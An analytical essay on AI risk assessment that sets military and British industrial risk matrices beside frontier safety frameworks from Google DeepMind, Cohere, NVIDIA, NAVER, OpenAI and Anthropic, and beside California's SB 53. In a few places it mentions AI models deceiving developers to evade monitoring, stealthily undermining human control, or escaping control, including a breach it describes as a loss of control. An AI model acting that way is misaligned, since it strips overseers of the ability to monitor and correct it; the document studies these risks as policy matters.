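### Cox's criticism

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised the whole method in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* One of his complaints is range compression, where a matrix gives very different risks the same rating, as it does with the epidemic and the medical advice. He also showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

His example, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells, uses an older edition of the military standard. One tank spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably deserve the highest frequency rating. The small spill has negligible severity and is rated Medium, while the larger leak is marginal or even critical and can be rated High. Yet five ounces an hour add up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the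 weekly leak. Once a hazard is in the top frequency class, any further increase in frequency has no effect on its rating. This is the reverse of the matrix's problem with the epidemic, and it underrates the kind of harm that a severity cutoff leaves out.

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards that are rarer the worse they are. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, in which frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 is high. Two highs make a high risk, two lows a low risk, and one of each a medium risk. Now suppose the hazards lie on a falling line:

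frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix rates the risk as low, and their product is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. The matrix rates it as a medium risk, but its product is 0.035, a quarter as large. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so setting priorities by this matrix would be worse than tossing a coin. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that ranking errors can happen even when frequency and severity are unrelated, but that a negative correlation like this one makes them more likely.

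This pattern is common in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk managers have already worked to make the most serious events rare. The paper tests Cox's argument on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that every more severe infection was also rarer.

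The matrix did better than Cox's theory might suggest. It rated each infection low or medium, and every medium risk that Vatanpour and colleagues compared was larger than the low ones. The low level did show range compression, since its largest risk was a thousand times its smallest. The researchers got a wrong ranking only after they added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the real data. Two of these, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions about priorities, but should not make decisions based on a cell's colour alone.

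### Better scales and their limits

A fairly simple remedy for the problem with the epidemic is to add severity classes above a single death. MIL-STD-882E allows programmes to adapt the matrix if they get formal approval and derive the new version from the original tables. The new classes work best if each covers the same multiple of deaths, such as 1 to 9 and 10 to 99, and the probability levels also rise by factors of ten. Vatanpour and colleagues report that another critic, Levine, proposed such logarithmic scales to deal with range compression.

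On logarithmic scales, severity and frequency can be added instead of multiplied. Each invented hazard gets a point for every factor of ten in deaths per event. It gains a point for every factor of ten above one event per year and loses a point for every factor of ten below. The water attack gets three points for thousands of deaths and loses two for happening once a century, for a total of one. The medical advice gets none for a single death and two for hundreds of cases a year, for a total of two. The epidemic gets seven and loses three, for a total of four. The scores are crude, but the ranking now matches expected deaths.

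Some organisations don't want that result. The Air Force's rules for Arnold state that the centre's matrix is deliberately not logarithmic on both axes, to reflect an aversion to hazards. A community may reasonably prefer ten separate deaths to one accident that kills ten, but it should then decide how much extra weight to give the accident. A matrix with uneven steps sets that weight through the layout of its cells, where it is hard to see.

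Another remedy is to estimate frequency and severity as numbers and multiply them to calculate the risk before placing it in the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues report that officials in Alberta do this for drinking water, and they think it probably prevents rankings that are worse than random. Among AI developers, Cohere and NVIDIA also rate likelihood, but most frameworks don't provide the values needed for this calculation.

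Numbers can mislead too. In the Canadian study, HIV has a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million donors, which gives a risk of 0.1. The TT virus, which is in a severity class for infections needing little or no treatment, has a severity of 10 but infects 30% of donors, so its risk is 3, thirty times that of HIV. This result depends on the choice to make each severity class ten times as bad as the one below. If each were a hundred times as bad, HIV would have by far the higher risk. Deaths are easy to count, but to compare a death with a manipulated voter or a defrauded pensioner, someone has to choose how many times worse the death is.

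A risk matrix can't add risks together, whatever scale it uses. An international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists this among the limitations of matrices, because nobody can say how many low risks make a medium one. A developer with a hundred different Medium hazards will see a hundred separate entries, each within a project manager's authority, and no entry for the total. To get the total, the developer would have to add up the expected harm outside the matrix.

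For rare disasters, all these methods also depend on estimates as uncertain as the one for the station roof. A tenfold error in the epidemic's 0.1% would change its expected toll by thousands of deaths a year. Supporters of severity cutoffs base an argument about tail risk on this uncertainty.

### Fifty deaths, at most once in 5,000 years

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), pairs a casualty figure with a frequency. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The rule is for a major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate. An HSE web page with the same title, updated in July 2024, still describes the document as the approach that inspectors use.

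OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also uses a figure of 50 deaths, but to help decide which dangers it covers. The British rule uses the figure to determine how rare an accident has to be. A plant where an accident could kill 60 people passes if that accident is expected once in 50,000 years, but fails if it is expected once in 500.

HSE developed the rule with FN-curves, graphs that show, for each number of deaths N, how often accidents might kill N people or more. The level came from the cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Analysts had estimated the risk to people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

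To cover other death tolls, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, treats the 50-death limit as one point on a line with a slope of −1. On logarithmic axes, this means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare:

maximum frequency per year = 0.01 ÷ N

For 50 deaths, the formula sets a limit of one in 5,000. For 5,000 deaths the limit is one in 500,000, so the invented water attack, at one in 100, is 5,000 times over it. For 10 million deaths the limit is one in a billion, and the epidemic is a million times over it. Unlike the military matrix, the formula has no top severity class that treats all disasters the same. It puts the epidemic 200 times further over the limit than the water attack, matching the ratio of their expected deaths.

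The line shouldn't be adopted unchanged as a limit for AI. HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a stadium crush. The scale also differs, since a chemical works endangers a town and the hypothetical service has a billion users. Still, the calculation shows that a rule can give extra weight to large death tolls without excluding small ones by definition.

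### What happens to the separate deaths

The 50-death rule doesn't cover the invented medical advice, because each case kills one person. HSE covers such cases with limits on each person's yearly risk of death. The limits for the public are the same as the nuclear ones, one in 10,000 and one in a million. The upper limit for workers is one in 1,000. The medical advice carries a risk of one in five million, which is well inside the "broadly acceptable" range. British inspectors could therefore overlook the 200 deaths too, if they looked only at the risk to each user.

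HSE recognises that such averages can hide a smaller group in much more danger. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, which is below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action and ran publicity campaigns about safety checks, partly because some landlords were skipping the checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. The average for an AI service could hide a similar group if most of the deaths were among users who were already ill.

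Between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable levels, a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which British engineers abbreviate to ALARP. The withdrawn guidance reduces this to asking the company what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. Cost is a good reason only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that a company might have to spend up to ten times the benefit when the risk is near the intolerable limit.

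A measure that prevented all 200 deaths from bad medical advice would be worth £330 million a year on that scale. With a ratio of one, the developer would have to adopt the measure if it cost up to that amount, and with a ratio of ten, up to £3.3 billion. For a broadly acceptable risk, however, companies following the guidance can presume that good practice is enough and need to consider only obvious and cheap additions. The developer would owe its users either a few warnings or a very large safety budget, depending again on whether the regulator looks at the risk to each user or the total risk.

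HSE's documents differ on how much extra weight a large accident deserves. *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgements about disproportionate cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". The withdrawn guidance notes that research had questioned formulas that give large accidents extra weight, and says the expected number of deaths is preferable as a measure of the risk from a site. It adds that HSE did not force companies to reduce risks that were a concern only because of the total number of people in danger. If a regulator used expected deaths for the AI service, the medical advice, with 200, would rank above the water attack, with 50.

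## Google DeepMind's lower tier and the likelihood ratings of Cohere and NVIDIA

A few AI developers have moved some way towards the methods of military and industrial safety engineers. In April 2026 Google DeepMind lowered the severity cutoff for some of the dangers in its framework. Cohere and NVIDIA rate how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be, and they list harms that happen every day.

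### A lower threshold in two of four domains

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two kinds of capability threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The new Tracked Capability Levels are for "significant but not severe" harm. The name is easy to confuse with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which include only dangers above OpenAI's severity cutoff.

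| Domain | Tracked level (significant harm) | Critical level (severe harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | The model helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | None | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
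| Harmful manipulation | None | The model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same result |
| AI research and misalignment | The model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | The model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

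A lower tier would cover the most harms in cyberattacks and manipulation, because small attacks and deceptions are so common. Google DeepMind says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its analysis of threats develops.

### What each level triggers

Before releasing a model at either level to the public, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and carries out a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. It releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged that risk acceptable. For a model stealthy enough to reach the tracked level for misalignment, the company repeats the assessment periodically and includes risky uses inside Google.

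When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must add a safety case to the assessment. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that staff notice a model approaching it before the next full round of tests. It also recommends a level of protection against model theft, and it aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

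Google DeepMind has already used its lower tier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for weapons, with about five pages on the critical level and about one on the tracked level.

Google DeepMind considers frequency when it assesses residual risk, as a military engineer does after testing. It may consider how widely it will deploy the model, since a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. It may also look at how often related incidents have happened and how bad they were. If those incidents suggest that many people will try to misuse a model at that level, the safeguards have to be stronger.

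But staff ask these questions only about a model that has reached a threshold in one of the four domains. A chatbot might give people the wrong dose of a medicine thousands of times a day, and this framework would not require anyone to consider the number of users.

In its assessment, Google DeepMind may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk because another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI has a similar exception, but must announce any use of it.

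### "Significant" and "severe"

The framework gives no number of deaths or dollars for "severe" or "significant". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that the two weapons thresholds differ only in these words and that Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference in practice. Suppose a model helps a small group carry out a chemical attack that kills forty people. Forty deaths clearly fall short of OpenAI's cutoff, but an outsider can't tell whether the attack is severe, significant or neither under Google DeepMind's framework, and so can't tell whether the company owed a safety case.

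The reviewer also found the stealth threshold vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The governance section doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer still considered the lower tier good practice and recommended that other companies adopt something like it. That seems right for the dangers the tier covers, because a company that starts work on safeguards when a model could help kill dozens is better prepared for one that could help kill thousands.

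However, the lower tier doesn't cover any new kind of harm. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research but added no domain, so insecure code, biased hiring advice and bad medical advice remain outside the framework at any level of severity. For risks beyond the framework, Google DeepMind refers on its website to Google's other responsibility and safety practices, much as OpenAI does in its footnote. Google DeepMind (2025) described the previous version as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity", and the new tier applies the same principle to less severe risks.

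### The manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's framework still has a category for manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

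The wording could allow for aggregate harm. The cyber threshold refers to attacks that are each "high impact", while the manipulation threshold sets no minimum harm for a single conversation. If a model conducted the conversations in the earlier example of a million $5,000 frauds, the company could perhaps count them as one severe harm, provided it had identified decisions about savings as a high-stakes context. It doesn't say whether it would. A model that made ordinary scams cheaper would probably not qualify, because it would not change anyone's beliefs more than existing scams do.

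Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. It argues against stricter security because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI used a similar point about society to justify removing persuasion from its framework, whereas Google DeepMind used it only to decide how much security to recommend and kept its tests for manipulation.

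### Cohere's ratings and its objection to catastrophes

Cohere sells AI to businesses, and its framework reflects what they worry about. Cohere (2025) rates four example harms by likelihood and severity.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory result when a model summarises CVs for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code written for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
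| Stories that contain child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Code for spreading malware | Low | High to very high |

OpenAI's framework would not cover any of these in its ordinary form. Cohere includes them because it limits its safety checks to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It objects to frameworks built around catastrophes such as nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on their likelihood immature. It argues that studies of biological weapons looked at whether a model gives people access to information, but neglected the other steps an attacker needs and did not systematically compare models with an internet search.

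This complaint about the evidence was reasonable in early 2025, but for autonomous models it has been much weaker since the Hugging Face breach. A company that waits for a danger to be observable may also see it for the first time in an accident.

Cohere says it rates discrimination as highly likely because "a large body of research" exists on the subject, but the amount of research on a harm doesn't show how often it happens. The ratings also depend on the customer. Cohere considers misuse unlikely mainly because employers control what their staff may do, and it acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. Some customers run its models on their own computers, where Cohere can't see the data and so can't count the failures.

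Cohere bases its launch decisions on whether evaluations show any significant regression from the previous version, not on the ratings. It investigates and fixes any regression before release, and its chief scientist has the final say. In principle, then, Cohere has to delay a model that has become more biased or writes less secure code.

A test for regressions can miss an increase in the total number of flaws, though. Suppose the old model put a security flaw into 2% of the programs it wrote, and the new one does the same. The new model passes, even if customers now request 100 million programs a year instead of ten million and the number with flaws rises from 200,000 to two million. Cohere would need a limit on the total, or at least a target for the rate, to notice the difference.

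The rule is also hard to enforce because Cohere doesn't specify how large a regression must be to count as significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Cohere 8%, the lowest score of the twelve companies, against a median of 18%. According to the review, vague commitments across the industry make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

### Insecure code on NVIDIA's scale

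NVIDIA, which is best known for its AI chips, also publishes models. It was not developing frontier models when it issued its framework in August 2025, so the document describes how it would treat one. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, list four hazards that such a model could present: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination". They score each hazard from 1 to 64:

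risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is scored from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other four factors is scored 0.5, 1 or 2. The first bracket represents severity, and the second represents how hard the hazard is to notice or foresee, so a hidden, random fault scores highest there.

Insecure code could score 30, calculated as 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1). It happens often, so it would get 4 for frequency. A flaw stays in a program until someone fixes it, so its duration would count as permanent (2), while the damage builds up gradually (0.5). The flaws are latent, which would give 2 for detectability, and spread evenly across programs, which would give 1 for predictability.

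NVIDIA then lowers the score by matching each safeguard to a factor. If a scanner caught most flaws before anyone used the code, frequency might fall to 2 and detectability to 0.5. The remaining risk would be 2 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 7.5. This helps engineers see what a safeguard is supposed to change.

But another engineer might reasonably decide that a program becomes vulnerable the moment it goes live. Onset would then be rated instantaneous, which scores 2 instead of 0.5, and the original score would rise from 30 to 48. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, observe that companies' AI risk practices rely heavily on such subjective scoring of likelihood and impact. NVIDIA's own sample entry, for disinformation, starts at 49, which the published values can't produce because the next possible score after 48 is 64. Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact figures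 mean little, but value them for comparing risks.

NVIDIA's formula goes most wrong when it is used to compare harms, because it doesn't include the number of victims or the money lost. An engineered epidemic with a very low probability gets 1 for frequency, and each bracket can add up to at most 4, so its score can't exceed 16 even if it would kill ten million people. Insecure code scores 30 and ranks well above the epidemic, whereas a severity cutoff would exclude the code altogether.

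NVIDIA makes up for this outside the formula. Before scoring any hazard, it places each model in one of five risk categories based on its use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model always starts in the top category, where an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, has to approve the detailed assessment. Staff also test such models against extreme but plausible scenarios. An epidemic risk with a score of 16 would therefore still reach senior people if it came from a frontier model.

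NVIDIA's approach requires a good deal of work for each model, and the company has many models. Simkin and colleagues say that prescribing particular safeguards for every risk in every model is infeasible. Engineering teams instead choose their own safeguards, with closer oversight for models in the higher categories. Two teams could therefore give the same hazard similar scores but protect users quite differently.

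### NAVER's turn towards everyday services

The South Korean internet company NAVER has gone furthest towards addressing common harms. Its first framework (NAVER, 2024) covered loss of control over AI and misuse, including biochemical weapons. NAVER planned to test frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Staff were to calculate "the probability of risks", but the company published no scale for doing so.

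NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (July 2026) starts from three things to protect: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. The company considers each for users, the wider public and the businesses around its services. The framework would easily cover a shopping assistant that steers people towards bad deals. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reported that NAVER now assesses the services people use, where it used to concentrate on the underlying models.

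NAVER's new matrix separates services in fields that Korean law treats as high-impact from ordinary ones, and divides the ordinary ones by how widely people use them. It doesn't rate likelihood, but breadth of use is a rough proxy for frequency, since a mistake in a popular service reaches more people. High-impact services with a large potential effect get an assessment before launch. For ordinary services with narrow use and little expected impact, NAVER sets some safety measures and then relies on fixing problems after launch.

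NAVER's 2024 matrix required staff to withhold some systems until they had added safeguards and barred them from deploying the riskiest at all. The 2026 matrix prescribes assessments and safety measures, but none of its categories forbids a launch. NAVER checks whether services meet its safety standards but does not publish those standards. The new framework also no longer mentions loss of control or biochemical weapons. NAVER, which runs services for tens of millions of people, could have kept both risks in the framework while covering shopping assistants.

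### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The nuclear and space industries use a more thorough method, probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break a possible accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step, and combine those estimates with the size of the damage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI developers, evaluators and regulators, with six bands of severity.

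| Severity band | Deaths, from | Financial damage, from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, which would match the $10 million per death in the bands on either side. The limits come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The lowest band ends at 21 deaths, the next at 21 × 34 = 714, and the next at 714 × 55 = 39,270, and the researchers round these figures. The bands get wider as they go up to reflect how harm can cascade through society. Unlike the military matrix, this scale therefore puts one death and ten million deaths in different bands.

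Likelihood has nine levels. The top one runs from a one in ten chance to certainty over the period of the assessment, such as a year, and most of the levels below it are each ten times less likely than the one above. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. The three invented hazards from the military comparison come out like this:

| Hazard | Severity band | Chance per year | Risk level |
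|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on water supplies, 5,000 deaths | 3 | 1 in 100 | 6 |
| Bad medical advice, each death counted alone | 1 | Almost certain | 4 |
| Bad medical advice, 200 deaths counted together | 2 | Almost certain | 5 |
| Engineered epidemic, 10 million deaths | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 7 |

The epidemic ranks highest, as it should. The water attack still ranks above the medical advice, although its expected toll is 50 deaths a year, against 200 for the medical advice. This difference in rank is not very robust, because the attack's one-in-100 chance lies on the border between two likelihood levels. At 0.9%, the attack would drop to level 5, the same as the medical advice when its harm is counted as a total.

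Wisakanto and colleagues explicitly allow for counting harms together. They list "accrual" as one way a risk can spread, in which small harms add up to a large one as more people use a system. Their example is a biased medical model whose skewed diagnoses accumulate until they affect public health. They also tell assessors to look for hazards from a model's incompetence as well as its skill, whereas frontier frameworks mostly test for skill.

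Insecure code gets a much higher rating when its accrued harm is counted. Suppose 100,000 companies use a coding model, and each year one in 1,000 suffers a break-in through a flaw that the model wrote, at an average cost of $200,000. A single break-in is too small for the lowest band, but the year's 100 break-ins cost $20 million in total, which puts them in band 1. Because they are almost certain to happen, they are at risk level 4. OpenAI's financial cutoff is 10,000 times that total.

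The method multiplies many estimates together, so their errors multiply too. For a misuse scenario, the assessor might multiply the chance that a model has a capability, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse does harm. With chances of 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is one in 1,000. If three estimates were each three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low, which is more than one level of likelihood. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision, and ask assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

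When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the final rating is the highest that someone can justify. This rule is cautious, but it moves rare disasters much further up the table than common harms, because estimates for rare disasters differ far more.

The summary that managers see shows only the highest risk level of any scenario for each part of the system, so a hundred scenarios at level 4 look the same as one. A careful reader could find the difference in a separate table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

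This method takes far more work than Cohere's four rows. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, connections to the outside world and possible effects on society, write scenarios for each, and record their reasoning. The researchers strongly recommend using a team. They offer shorter and longer versions of the procedure and a spreadsheet to guide assessors. CARMA, the group that developed the method, listed only early test versions of the spreadsheet in *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool* in 2025.

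A company that used the method would know which of its risks were largest, but Wisakanto and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to whoever uses the results. A developer could rate its model at 7, publish its full reasoning and still release the model, unless its own framework or a regulator had already set a limit.

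## California's 50-death definition and the second set of company documents

California wrote a severity cutoff into law in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as several already did voluntarily. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, pointed out that developers now face monetary penalties if they break the commitments in those frameworks.

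Lawmakers borrowed a good deal from the companies' frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls these frameworks a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 53 shares the companies' focus on large disasters, but its cutoff is 50 people, compared with thousands for OpenAI.

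### A number and a list of causes

In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

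- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the definition's exceptions, which are risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

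The definition covers likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material". Unlike the British rule for industrial plants, it sets no maximum frequency, so a Californian developer has to decide for itself whether a one-in-a-million chance is material.

The list of causes makes the definition narrower than the 50-death threshold alone would. In the attack on a hospital network that kills 60 patients, the deaths would count if a model ran the attack on its own. If a human hacker directed the model at every step, they probably wouldn't, because the clause about helping people covers only weapons of mass destruction.

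### Ten thousand deaths, one at a time

The single-incident rule requires all the deaths or losses to come from one incident, so 10,000 separate cases don't add up to one large harm. OpenAI's cutoff doesn't specify whether separate cases can be added together.

Suppose an AI service with a billion users gives wrong medical advice, and one user in 100,000 dies from it each year. Those 10,000 deaths would happen in different homes and on different days, so the law would treat them as 10,000 separate incidents, none of which would reach the 51 deaths needed to meet the definition. If a model-run cyberattack killed 51 people once a decade, each attack would meet the definition, even though the attacks would average about five deaths a year and the bad advice would kill nearly 2,000 times as many people.

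A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty model was the single incident, but the wording makes this difficult. The incident has to involve the model doing something on the list, and giving bad advice is not on it. For the same reason, the definition would probably exclude a hospital system that recommended a fatal dose for 60 patients in one night, even though that would clearly be one incident.

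The million $5,000 frauds imagined earlier add up to $5 billion, five times the legal threshold. If many scammers each used a model to write their messages, none of the frauds would count, because they would be separate incidents with people in charge of them. But if one model, acting on its own, emptied a million bank accounts over a weekend, the same loss would probably qualify as a single incident of theft. The definition can therefore include small harms to many people, as long as one autonomous action causes them all.

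An earlier draft of the bill might have covered more of the frequent, lesser harms. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that the draft set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, but counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. Legislators later halved the number of people, which brought in smaller attacks, and removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". The removal probably mattered more for frequent harms, since a gang's year-long fraud campaign is a scheme in the ordinary sense, even if each victim loses little.

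There is a decent argument for the narrower wording. In a service with a billion users, 51 deaths a year is about one death per 20 million users. If separate deaths counted together, almost any popular chatbot might meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer help identify models that could assist with a pandemic. That is a reason to handle common harms under a separate heading with its own duties, but SB 53 has no such heading.

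The law also applies only to frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as including foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Models trained with less computing power can also cause common harms. A small, cheap chatbot can give bad medical advice, and probably gives more of it than a frontier model does.

### What a company must report

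Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

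For stolen weights and loss of control, the threshold is one injured person rather than 50 deaths. But the harm must still come from a security failure or a model out of control. If a user dies after following a chatbot's advice while the model is working as its developer intended, the company has nothing to report under this law, no matter how many such deaths occur. It also doesn't have to report insecure code, biased hiring advice or ordinary scams.

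Most people would call the Hugging Face breach a loss of control, but it would not have been reportable on that ground because it injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, or if some other law required it.

Companies can still track lesser incidents internally. OpenAI describes an incident response plan that is broader in scope than the law. Staff may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, a support ticket, the press or a regulator. They decide whether it counts as a safety incident, rate its severity, look for the cause, and then check whether any law requires a report. A lesser incident can go through nearly all of these steps without anyone outside OpenAI hearing of it.

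Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials might learn of a danger from these summaries before anyone is hurt, but the summaries cover only dangers above the cutoff.

### OpenAI's two cutoffs

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework's severity cutoff is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which stayed in force.

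| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured, so at least 2,000 | More than 50 deaths | About 40 times |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars, so at least $200 billion | $1 billion | 200 times |
| Money per death, at those minimums | $100 million | $20 million | 5 times |
| Single incident only? | Not stated | Yes, for these figures | |

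SB 53's figure counts people who die or suffer serious injury, while OpenAI's document refers to "fatalities". A gas attack that seriously injured 300 people and killed none would exceed the legal figure but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI gives its figures as examples of severe harm and could include the gas attack anyway.

The cutoff is 40 times lower, but the capability thresholds are not lower, at least for cyberattacks. The governance framework sorts models into three tiers. The top tier describes almost exactly the ability that OpenAI calls "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. The middle tier, like the "High" threshold, includes the ability to scale up existing cyberattacks.

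A model that can break into a hospital network can probably break into a power grid, and no test can show whether there will eventually be 51 victims or 5,000. Capability thresholds are too coarse to distinguish the two cutoffs, so a company can adopt a much lower cutoff on paper and go on testing for the same abilities.

For cyberattacks, the bottom tier includes models that offer no more than public sources do, or that give material technical help with known methods of attack. This partly restores what OpenAI lost when it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025. The document does not list the safeguards for each tier, so it is unclear what OpenAI would do differently for a model in the bottom one.

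OpenAI estimates the probability of harm as well as its severity for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It then considers the scale and probability of the risk that remains after safeguards, and does not release a model if that risk exceeds acceptable levels. This resembles the military procedure, except that OpenAI publishes no number or matrix defining acceptable risk.

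### Manipulation returns without a test

The governance framework covers a fourth danger, harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy.

However, OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation. It provides tables for the other three dangers, but only a paragraph on manipulation, which calls its approach exploratory. The company says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may be a better remedy than testing beforehand. It gave much the same reason for removing persuasion in 2025. So although manipulation is in scope again, there is no published score that could delay a release. Google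 DeepMind does have a threshold for manipulation.

The new category is also narrower than the old one. The 2023 category included scams and phishing, while the 2026 definition gives only political and public examples. A model that persuaded pensioners to hand over their savings might count as strategically distorting human behaviour, but the definition doesn't require OpenAI to treat it that way.

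Anthropic has made a similar change. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the document it uses for legal compliance now covers harmful manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary policy do not. Both companies therefore include manipulation when answering to regulators but not when setting their own priorities. The European code is a more likely reason for this than SB 53, because the code names manipulation as a systemic risk and SB 53 does not include it among its listed causes.

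### Anthropic's change from figures to words

Anthropic once had nearly the same cutoff that OpenAI has today. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be one that would not have happened without the model. SB 53 covers smaller harms and requires only that a model contribute materially to them.

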